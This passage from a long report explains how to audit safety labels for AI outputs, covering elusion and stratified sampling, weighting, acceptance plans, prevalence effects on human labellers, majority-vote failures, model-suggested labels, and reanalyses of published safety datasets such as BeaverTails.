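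The sample must also cover every route by which a violation could be missed. In some legal searches, people read part of the collection and software rejects the rest unread. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that elusion sampling alone can give a poor estimate of recall, and distinguishes documents that people read and rejected from those that nobody read. A sample of the unread documents cannot reveal mistakes made by the people who read the others. Safety labelling is more likely to have the opposite problem, where an audit of outputs that people labelled safe cannot find violations that an automated filter passed without human review.

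### Sampling by category of harm

An elusion test of the whole "safe" pile can have the same weakness as an overall sensitivity, because the sample may contain almost nothing from a rare category. Of A's 60 missed violations, 39 were dangerous medical advice, 18 harassment and 3 graphic violence. A random sample of 1,000 from the pile would contain about 4 of the medical violations and probably none of the graphic violence.

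Auditors can often sort outputs by the topic of the user's question, even though they can't sort missed violations by harm before finding them. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 outputs answer medical questions, including all 40 that give dangerous medical advice. A caught one of those 40 and raised 5 false alarms, so A marked the other 394 medical outputs safe, including 39 that were dangerous. A random sample of 100 from the 394 would contain about 10 missed violations, more than twice as many as the general sample of 1,000.

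Stratification means dividing the outputs into groups and sampling separately from each. It ensures that the audit includes enough outputs from every group, but the total sample grows with the number of groups. To show a sensitivity of 90% in each of the 14 harm categories used by BeaverTails, auditors would need at least 29 unsafe outputs per category, or 406 in total, with no misses. Even then, each of the 14 bounds would have a 5% chance of being wrong. Keeping the chance that any of them is wrong below 5% would take 54 unsafe outputs per category.

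If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, reviewers would have to check about 290,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 29 examples. Few projects can review that many, so most either search where the harm is more likely or do without a sensitivity estimate for that category.

### Oversampling and weights

Auditors can also use an automated classifier to divide A's 9,940 "safe" outputs. Suppose it scores 940 as risky and the other 9,000 as ordinary. The risky group contains 48 missed violations and the ordinary group contains 12. The auditors check a quarter of the risky group and a twelfth of the ordinary group.

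| | Risky | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs labelled safe | 940 | 9,000 | 9,940 |
| Outputs checked | 235 | 750 | 985 |
| Chance of selection | 1/4 | 1/12 | |
| Missed violations found | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Weight | 4 | 12 | |
| Estimated missed violations | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The estimate weights each missed violation by the inverse of its chance of selection. The 12 found in the risky group count as 4 each and the 1 found in the ordinary group counts as 12, so the estimated total is (12 × 4) + (1 × 12), or 60. This is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The audit finds about twice as many missed violations as a uniform sample of 1,000, and the standard error of the estimated total falls from about 23 to about 16. Pinterest's daily sampling system, covered later, uses weights of this kind to measure policy violations.

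Without the weights, the audit would overstate the number of missed violations. It found 13 in 985 checks, a rate of 1.3%, which is more than double the true elusion rate of 0.6%. Applying 1.3% to the whole pile would give about 131 missed violations and a sensitivity of 23% instead of 40%.

An unweighted sample can also make a poor labeller look excellent. Suppose auditors want a balanced sample, so they check all 60 outputs that A flagged and 60 that A marked safe. They confirm 40 of the flags. There is about a 70% chance that the 60 "safe" outputs contain no missed violations, in which case the auditors could report that A caught 40 of 40 unsafe outputs, a sensitivity of 100%. Accuracy in the same sample would be 83%, compared with A's true accuracy of 99.2%. With weights, the 60 "safe" outputs would represent all 9,940 that A marked safe, so finding even one missed violation would add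 about 166 to the estimated total of unsafe outputs.

Weighting works only if every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so auditors can't leave out the ordinary group because they expect it to be clean. That group also strongly affects the estimate. If they had found nothing in the 750 ordinary outputs they checked, the estimate would have been 48, but the group could still have contained up to about 36 missed violations. If the classifier misses the same kinds of violations as the labellers, most missed violations will be in the ordinary group, and the audit will be less precise than a uniform one.

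### Audits that look for errors

Finding and correcting as many wrong labels as possible is a different aim from estimating how many there are. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) describes a model trained at Apple to predict which labels were wrong. The labellers had rated search results for music, video and mobile apps on a five-point scale from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". The dataset contained 42,611 tasks by 751 labellers, and experts who had helped to develop the guidelines checked every task.

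The model predicted labelling errors from the task, the labeller's recent error rate and experience, the time spent and the label itself. Its predictions were moderately good. Given a randomly chosen wrong label and a randomly chosen correct one, it assigned the wrong label a higher risk of error 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the product.

Peters and colleagues then ranked the held-out tasks by predicted risk and compared this order with random selection. For music, auditors would have found 80% of the errors in roughly 3,000 checks, instead of roughly 5,000 with random selection. Among the first 100 music tasks in the ranking, an audit was more than four times as likely to find an error as a random audit. These results are retrospective, from tasks experts had already checked, and about one label in ten was wrong. Missed violations in safety labelling can be far rarer and may be harder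 to predict.

A project that audits only the labels ranked most likely to be wrong can't use the share of errors it finds as the error rate for all its labels. Peters and colleagues warn that such rates are biased strongly upward, and leave the correction to future research. Klie and colleagues consider automatic error detection less suitable than random sampling for estimating error rates for the same reason. Weighting can't correct the bias, because the lower-ranked labels had no chance of selection. To estimate the rate, a project could run a separate random audit, or sample all labels at random with higher probabilities for the riskier ones and record those probabilities. Human checks of automated judges involve the same choice between uniform and targeted samples.

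### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A client who receives labels in batches may need only a rule for deciding whether to accept each batch, not an estimate of its error. Acceptance sampling provides one. Inspectors check n items and accept the batch if no more than c are defective. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, developed an early version to protect buyers from defective products at minimum inspection cost. The US military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

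The chance that a large batch with error rate p passes is the chance of finding c errors or fewer:

P(accept) = Σ, from d = 0 to c, of [n! ÷ (d!(n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

The operating characteristic curve plots this chance against the batch's error rate. If auditors check 50 labels and allow at most one error, the curve passes through these points:

| Error rate in the batch | Chance of acceptance |
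|---|---|
| 0.8% | 94% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% |

More than a quarter of batches with 5% errors pass, which might surprise a client who wanted no more than 2%. Allowing more errors in the sample lets more of these batches through. In a worked example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, inspectors check 52 items and allow three defects, and a batch with 5% defects passes 74% of the time. BeaverTails also used an acceptance plan, accepting batches with at least 90% agreement. If the researchers had checked 50 labels per batch, a batch in which they would have disputed 10% of all its labels would have passed about 62% of the time.

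A sampling plan has to balance two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch at a specified unacceptable error rate, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch of normal quality. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) consider batches of 1,000 pieces and allow a 10% consumer's risk for batches that are 3% defective. Checking 75 pieces and allowing no defects meets this condition, as does checking 170 and allowing two. But if normal batches are 0.45% defective, the first plan rejects 29% of them and the second rejects 4%. Since inspectors then check every piece in a rejected batch, the second plan requires less inspection overall, averaging 205 pieces per batch compared with 340.

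Inspectors can save more work by checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset of news sentences in which 6.4% had labelling errors, using a plan designed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. Sequential checking took an average of 92 sentences, compared with 585 for a fixed-size sample. The advantage shrinks when the error rate is between 1% and 3%, because it then takes more checks to reach a clear result.

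Passing the test doesn't establish the quality of a batch. A consumer's risk of 10% does not mean 10% of accepted batches are bad. If every batch from a contractor has 5% errors, about 28% will pass the plan with 50 checks, and those batches are no better than the ones that fail. Accepted work is better than the submitted work as a whole only if the contractor corrects failed batches or if some batches were better than others to begin with.

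ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026) applies to a continuing series of batches and includes rules for switching to stricter inspection when quality falls. It must also be applied separately to each producer and production process. A client who combined batches from two labelling contractors could accept poor work from one because the other's was good.

These plans also count all errors together unless the client separates them. A and B would each pass the plan with 50 checks about 94% of the time, and someone who marked everything safe would pass 91% of the time. A client concerned about missed violations could set a separate limit for them and sample only outputs labelled safe. Sampling may not be appropriate for the most serious harms. Dodge and Romig say that it may be unsuitable for characteristics of "vital importance" if inspectors can check every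 piece, and ISO 2859-1 has a separate clause on critical defects.

### What breaks the calculation

These calculations all assume that auditors choose labels at random, judge them correctly and decide in advance when to stop. Any of these assumptions can fail without anyone intending to mislead.

Errors often cluster, because one labeller misunderstands a rule or several answers to the same prompt share a problem. A simple random sample of individual labels still gives a valid estimate for the batch it came from, but auditors may find it easier to check all the answers to a few prompts or all the work from one shift. Suppose they check 10 answers to each of 30 prompts, and the labels for each prompt are either all right or all wrong. The 300 checks then provide only 30 independent observations, so finding no errors puts the upper bound on the error rate at 9.5% instead of 1%. Klie and colleagues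 recommend choosing units large enough to keep dependent labels together, such as whole sentences instead of the individual names within them.

Even a random audit can miss one bad labeller. If 20 people share the 10,000 outputs equally and one marks everything safe, an audit of 300 labels will include about 15 of theirs. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, the chance that those 15 include an error is only about 14%. The audit also covers only the people who did the work, so a bound from one month's labels may not apply after half the team has changed.

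Auditors who see the first label, as they do on Meta's labelling platform, may defer to it. Peters and colleagues warn that auditors could instead become prejudiced against labels if they know the most suspicious ones come first, and recommend showing the selected tasks in random order without their risk scores. A stricter design would also hide the first label and ask the auditor to label the output from scratch.

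Independent auditors make mistakes too. Dodge and Romig's tables assume that an inspector never overlooks a defect. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* makes a similar assumption in an example where reviewers find 5 relevant documents among 383 rejected ones. Its range of 400 to 3,000 missed documents in a collection of 100,000 accounts for sampling error but not for reviewer error.

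If an auditor recognises only half of the violations that A missed, the sample of 1,000 "safe" outputs would yield 3 violations instead of 6, and the estimate of A's sensitivity would rise from 40% to 57%. The upper bound on the error rate from a clean sample would also be too low. Dividing the bound by the auditor's sensitivity corrects this. For 300 clean checks, the corrected bound is about 2% instead of 1%.

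False alarms by the auditor can distort the estimates as much. B missed no violations, but an auditor who wrongly called 0.5% of safe outputs unsafe would report about 5 misses in a sample of 1,000. Scaling up would give an estimate of about 49 missed violations and a sensitivity of 67%. A second expert could remove most of these mistakes by reviewing the disputed labels. Finding violations that both the labeller and the auditor marked safe would require also reviewing some labels on which they agreed. A larger sample will not reveal a dangerous dose if nobody involved has the medical knowledge to recognise it.

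An audit result also loses its meaning if the project keeps checking until the result looks good. A batch with 3% errors has about a 5% chance of producing a clean sample of 100. If a project draws up to ten such samples and reports the first clean one, the chance rises to 39%, but the project still reports a bound of 3% with 95% confidence. Resubmitting a failed batch unchanged causes the same problem. Under the plan with 50 checks, a batch with 5% errors has a 28% chance of passing the first time and an 81% chance of passing within five attempts. Sequential plans avoid this because they set the stopping limits before the first check and include every result. A project using any other design can fix the sample size in advance and report every sample it draws.

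## Experiments on how people label rare cases

The calculations so far treat a labeller's sensitivity as fixed. In many experiments, however, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A labeller who catches 90% of violations on a test where half the items are unsafe may catch a smaller share in ordinary work where 1% are unsafe, even if the items are equally difficult to judge.

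### Visual search

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Their sensitivity therefore fell from 93% to 70%. If the Rogan–Gladen correction used the 93% measured on balanced displays to estimate the base rate at the lower prevalence, the estimate would be about a quarter too low, assuming the correct specificity.

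The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may be because the rare ones were harder to see. If safety labelling works in the same way, labellers could be good at catching common violations but poor at catching a harm that appears once in several thousand outputs.

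Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport security officers were also susceptible.

### Road hazards

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether prevalence effects also occur with brief, moving scenes. In their first experiment, 16 licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and in 20 of 500 in another session on a different day. After each answer, the screen showed "correct" or "incorrect". The accuracy figures below are calculated from the two published error rates.

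| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 97.1% |

Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points while the miss rate more than doubled. Someone who answered "no hazard" every time would have been 96% accurate in the second session.

Kosovicheva and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes, a weaker ability to recognise hazards and a greater reluctance to report them:

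d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the same as sensitivity, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that people distinguish hazards from ordinary scenes better. A higher c, the criterion, means that they need more evidence before they report a hazard. When hazards became rare, c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while d′ did not change significantly (2.31 to 2.53). The drivers could tell hazards from ordinary scenes about as well as before, but they reported fewer of the doubtful cases.

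This shift can be reasonable for a labeller who wants to be right as often as possible. That labeller should mark an output unsafe only if it is more than 50% likely to be unsafe, and a doubtful output is less likely to be unsafe when violations are rare. A client who considers a missed violation ten times as harmful as a false alarm would want the labeller to flag any output with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being unsafe. A project that pays or ranks labellers by plain accuracy therefore encourages them to use a higher threshold than this client wants.

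In a further experiment, people could correct their answers but still missed 34.1% of hazards when hazards were rare, compared with 18.0% when they were common, so keyboard slips were not the main cause of the extra misses. In another experiment, people missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. The second figure is imprecise because each of the 32 participants saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence. Half of the participants had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but it made no significant difference.

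Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on inattention. They studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. If inattention is also the main cause in labelling, shorter sessions might help more than asking labellers to lower their threshold, since someone who isn't reading an output can't apply a threshold to it.

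### The role of feedback

When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling drivers whether each answer was correct, the drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that was not significant. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) found a similar dependence on feedback among 803 users of a medical image labelling app. The users sorted pictures of skin lesions into melanomas and moles, in blocks where 20% or 50% were melanomas. With feedback, they missed more melanomas at the lower prevalence. Without feedback, they missed slightly fewer at the lower prevalence, but the difference was not significant. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted their criteria to the prevalence only when they received feedback.

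Caruso, Fox and colleagues review an explanation for this pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). With feedback, people learn that targets are rare because one "no" after another is confirmed. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make them doubt their idea of the target and start to include ambiguous cases. In one experiment without feedback, people sorting coloured patches called more of the ambiguous ones blue as blue patches became rarer.

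Safety labellers rarely learn whether their ordinary labels were right, but many projects give them feedback on known-answer items. The share of violations among those items could therefore affect how labellers judge the rest. The effect can also outlast a single batch. Wolfe found that people were more reluctant to report melanoma if they had received feedback in the previous block when it was rare, and more willing if they had received feedback when it was common.

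### A reanalysis of blood-cell labels

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a project combines several people's labels. It first reanalyses two experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into "blast" cells, which the instructions described as cancerous, and other cells. Three specialists in blood pathology supplied the reference labels.

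In the first experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the images showed blasts. In the second, 57 students began with balanced blocks and then moved to blocks with either 10% or 90% blasts. As blasts became rarer, students in both experiments missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

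The students received no feedback during the main task, so the effect does not require feedback. But they knew the exact share of blasts before each block, which may have influenced them in the same way as feedback. A safety team could influence its labellers similarly by telling them to expect one violation in a hundred outputs.

Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers for each image and took the majority answer. Voting reduced both kinds of error in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence the majority missed more blasts than the average student. The miss rate also rose as the number of voters increased from one to three, five and seven.

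### Why a majority vote can miss more

A majority of three misses a violation if at least two of the labellers miss it. If each labeller independently misses a share m of violations, the majority misses

m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

If labellers independently miss more than half of the rare cases, but not all of them, a majority vote misses even more, because voting favours the answer most labellers tend to give. If each labeller misses 60%, a majority of three misses about 65% and a majority of seven about 71%. If each misses 30%, the figures fall to about 22% and 13%.

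Accuracy can rise even as the vote misses more violations. In an invented example, 10% of outputs are unsafe, and each labeller misses 60% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones.

| | One labeller | Majority of three | Unsafe if any of three flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 60% | 65% | 22% |
| Safe outputs flagged | 3% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | 91.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

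The majority vote has the highest accuracy and misses the most violations. Marking an output unsafe whenever anyone flags it catches far more violations, but it is about as accurate as marking everything safe. It also produces many false alarms, which an expert could review.

Voting can also fail when individual labellers do fairly well, because their errors are not independent. If they all overlook the same 30% of violations, the majority misses that 30% however many people vote. Epping and colleagues argue that the prevalence effect produces such shared errors, since everyone sees the same stream of mostly negative items. Adding votes would not help if the whole group's threshold for flagging a violation is too high.

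### The DiagnosUs experiment

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Two of the six researchers list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. The 290 participants did the same blood-cell task, and each completed at least 200 trials. They received feedback on a third of the images, and their answers to these determined the rankings. The rest stood in for the unlabelled images that a client would want labelled. The researchers knew the answers to these too, but gave participants no feedback on them.

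Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images for every participant, and either 20% or 50% of the known-answer images. Participants either answered yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability that an image showed a blast. The researchers combined these conditions to make four groups of 67 to 75 people. The platform ranked the yes-or-no groups by accuracy on the known-answer images and the slider groups by a score that rewarded well-judged probabilities.

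With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate and raised the false alarm rate, bringing the two much closer together, though the paper shows the exact rates for balanced feedback only in charts. The share of blasts among the unlabelled images was the same under both kinds of feedback, so the difference came from the feedback people had received on other images.

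The balanced groups also saw more blasts overall. Blasts made up 50% of a third of their images and 20% of the rest, or about 30% in total, so some of the change may have come from exposure rather than feedback. Safety projects may be less able to use this method. If known-answer items made up 5% of the work, as in Claru's project, and half of them were unsafe, adding them to a stream with 1% violations would raise the total to only about 3.5%. The experiment did not test whether such a small share of known-answer items would change labellers' decisions.

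Epping and colleagues also combined nine people's answers per image. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the majority vote on yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts. Averaging the slider answers and counting an image as a blast if the average was above 50% missed considerably fewer. A probability keeps information that a yes-or-no label discards, since someone who sees a 40% chance of a blast and someone who sees a 1% chance both answer "no".

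Probabilities can also be corrected afterwards. The researchers adjusted each probability p with this formula:

ln[f(p) ÷ (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

Here f(p) is the adjusted probability, β shifts the estimates up or down, and α spreads them out or draws them together. The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. For illustration, with α = 1 and β = 1, an estimate of 30% becomes about 54%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

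When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, correcting each person's estimates separately made the results worse, and individuals missed about 58% of blasts. Someone who completed 200 trials would have seen only about 13 blasts with known answers, too few for a reliable fit. The group average still badly underestimated blasts. Roughly three quarters of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts. A second correction, applied to the group average, reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

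The errors largely carried over to image classifiers trained on the labels. A classifier trained on the yes-or-no majority labels from the group with 20% feedback missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels themselves.

Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of known-answer items, a balanced one for giving feedback and one that matches the ordinary work for measuring performance. If violations are rare, the second set would have to be very large, as the audit calculations showed. Auditing finished labels with known selection probabilities avoids this problem, because the labellers have already done their work under ordinary conditions. But the prevalence effect could also apply to the auditors. Violations are even rarer in an elusion test than in the original stream, so the auditors may overlook many of them.

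Earlier attempts to reduce the effect had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods, including working in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only one improved the detection of rare targets: brief periods of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Adding known violations to a labelling stream may therefore be no better than having a second person label each output.

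### Labels suggested by a model

Labellers can also miss the same violations because they have all seen the same suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Half of the excerpts were about health and vaccination in New York, and half were about problems facing marginalised communities in Boston. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted in the answer form. For one group, a short heading before each list identified the suggestions as coming from AI. The experiment appears to be the controlled study presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics that the Hindustan Times article cites.

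Five workers labelled each New York excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. A reader who saw only the higher agreement might mistake it for better labelling.

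The suggestions also raised the models' scores. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against labels from unassisted workers. Each model scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Unassisted workers found one theme, "Basing decisions on data", in 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found it in 19. A similar change in safety labelling would alter the measured violation rate.

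The assisted workers spent no less time per excerpt than the unassisted group and failed the comprehension checks about as often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They also felt more confident. The experiment can't establish that their labels got worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and the comparison was with other crowd workers rather than experts. Some suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. But the experiment does show that labels chosen with a model's suggestions in view are not an independent check on that model. If the model marks a dangerous answer safe and several labellers accept the suggestion, a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

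### What contractors told a reporter

Some labellers use a model without the client's knowledge. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, where the work includes rating and critiquing ChatGPT's responses. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted to using it. Internal documents prohibited AI assistance and told reviewers to look for an overall pattern instead of relying on detection software. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

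A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they had either chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as doubting that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating responses.

These accounts come from a few anonymous people and don't show how often people used AI or answered at random. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is an impression and leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. The accounts also concern rating responses in general, which is a broader task than marking outputs safe or unsafe.

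Items with known answers would quickly expose someone who labels at random, but someone who copies a capable model's answers could easily pass. A client who used those copied labels to check a similar model would partly be comparing that model with itself.

The fourth contractor may also have underestimated the effect on small panels. Assuming independent errors, a majority vote of three careful labellers who each miss 30% of violations misses 22%. If one of the three answers at random instead, the majority misses 30%, the same as a single careful labeller.

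### From images to text

Nearly all the evidence on prevalence comes from images or video. A search found no experiments that varied the share of violations in text moderation, email screening or the reading of model outputs. Researchers have practical reasons for avoiding realistic proportions. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing emails, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine messages and lists this as a limitation, but a realistic share would have required participants to judge far more emails.

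The change in threshold affects how people decide, so there is some reason to expect it when they label text. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect also appeared when people matched unfamiliar faces, provided they received feedback. They also describe a second threshold, for how long someone searches before giving up. A labeller who expects a long answer to be harmless might stop reading before reaching the one dangerous instruction.

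But the effect could differ in size, and even in direction, in safety labelling. Experts may disagree about how to interpret and apply a safety policy, whereas a blast cell has a definite identity. Labellers who get no feedback might start to treat milder outputs as violations when serious ones become rare, as people did with the coloured patches. Epping and colleagues also note that the effect may differ in content moderation. The miss rates from these experiments should therefore not serve as estimates for safety labellers.

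A project could measure the effect on its own labellers by planting the same known violations in two streams, one with many other violations and one with few. If 20 people each read 500 outputs from one stream, including 5 planted violations, the project would have 100 judgements of planted violations for that stream. If the labellers caught 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, assuming the judgements were independent. That is small enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the road-hazard study.

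## Second reviews of published safety datasets

Researchers have rechecked the labels in several public safety datasets. Some checks compare a label with the labels on similar texts, some use a language model's verdict, and others have people review the items again. The results show how much the measured error rate depends on the kind of check. Unsafe items are fairly common in most of these datasets, so the results can't show how many violations labellers miss when violations are rare.

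### Suspected errors and similar texts

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used an algorithm to check 11 sets of labels. The share of suspected errors averaged 6.16% and ranged from about 2% to just over 15%. Seven of the sets rate the same online comments, from the Civil Comments collection, for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities. The other four, which contain conversations with AI models, are BeaverTails, Safe RLHF, and Anthropic's Harmless and Red-Team datasets.

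The algorithm avoids the expense of new labels. Collecting ten human judgements per comment for Civil Comments had cost roughly two million dollars. The algorithm converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and finds each text's nearest neighbours. It assumes that close neighbours have the same true label, so a "safe" label on a text whose neighbours are labelled "unsafe" may be wrong.

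To estimate the error rates, the algorithm counts how often a text and its two nearest neighbours have each combination of labels. For safe-or-unsafe labels, the calculation reduces to three equations:

share of texts labelled unsafe = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

share of pairs both labelled unsafe = p × Se² + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)²

share of trios all labelled unsafe = p × Se³ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)³

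Here p is the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. If every label were right, the three shares would be equal, because neighbours would always match. For example, with a base rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, the shares would be 7.8%, 3.6% and 2.2%. The algorithm finds the values of p, Se and Sp that best fit the observed shares. The result is a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label.

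The algorithm then scores every label by how well it matches the neighbours' labels. It flags the lowest-scoring "safe" labels, up to the number of wrong ones estimated from the transition matrix, and does the same for the "unsafe" labels.

Like agreement between labellers, this method can't reveal a mistake that every labeller makes, because the neighbouring labels then match. It can also flag correct labels where a small difference in wording matters, as it can between a refusal and a harmful answer to the same question.

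The transition matrix separates missed violations from false alarms:

| Dataset | Labels flagged as errors | Estimated false alarm rate | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 4.82% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

The estimates for BeaverTails imply that 11% to 15% of its labels are wrong, about twice the share that the algorithm flagged. The gap is far larger for comment toxicity. Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning as conservative, so the 6.16% average is better understood as the share of labels they changed than as an estimate of the error rate.

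They also combine the two error rates into a "credibility" score. For two labels, it is

credibility = 1 − √[(false alarm rate² + miss rate²) ÷ 2]

BeaverTails scores 86.6%. Like balanced accuracy, the score doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

### Human checks of the flagged labels

Zhu and colleagues warn that human annotators had not fully verified the suspected errors. In one check, in-house reviewers re-examined the toxicity labels of 1,000 comments the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 randomly chosen from those it had not. They found 415 errors in the first group and 189 in the second. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm detected 415 of the 604 errors, or 69%.

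That percentage gives flagged and unflagged comments equal weight, although the algorithm flagged fewer than 5% of the comments. Weighting each sample by the size of its group suggests that about 20% of all the labels are wrong and that the algorithm flagged only about one in ten of the errors.

The flags were also much less reliable for missed violations than for false alarms. Of the 1,000 flagged comments, 903 had "non-toxic" labels, and the reviewers considered 342 of these (38%) toxic. The other 97 had "toxic" labels, and the reviewers considered 73 of them (75%) non-toxic. Changing all 1,000 labels would have corrected 415 and made 585 correct ones wrong. The paper does not give the same breakdown for the 189 errors among the unflagged comments.

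A smaller check gave a more favourable result. Zhu and colleagues randomly sampled 200 items from each of three datasets and had two versions of ChatGPT label them. A person then read the texts and ChatGPT's explanations and chose the reference labels.

| | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 91.0% | 95.3% |
| BeaverTails | 89.3% | 95.9% |
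| Safe RLHF | 91.5% | 96.6% |

For the comments, an improvement of this size would require more than nine in ten of the algorithm's changes to be right, but the in-house reviewers upheld about four in ten. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The explanations may have influenced the person who set the reference labels, much as model suggestions influenced the crowd workers studied by Schroeder and colleagues. The exact percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 200, and the paper doesn't explain why.

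The original comment labels also depend on a cutoff. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of raters had called it toxic. If 35% had done so, a reviewer who agreed with the other 65% would appear to have found an error.

### Labels that answered a different question

Anthropic's Harmless dataset had the highest share of suspected errors, but its labels were only meant to compare responses. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, workers saw two responses and had to pick the more harmful one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless". If both were harmful, that label was wrong even though the worker had chosen correctly.

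One flagged conversation gives advice on drugging someone at a bar but was labelled "harmless", probably because the other conversation in its pair was worse. The labels on the separated conversations looked almost random, with estimated error rates of about 50% in both directions, which Zhu and colleagues attribute mainly to splitting the pairs. When they kept the pairs together and checked which conversation was more harmful, the algorithm flagged 5.4% of the pairs, compared with 15.11% of the separate conversations.

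The Red-Team dataset's original scores rate the harmfulness of whole conversations, but Zhu and colleagues also split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation. In one flagged exchange, the user asks for help coming up with a plan and the model asks what kind of help. The exchange is harmless, and its "harmful" label probably came from something said elsewhere in the conversation.

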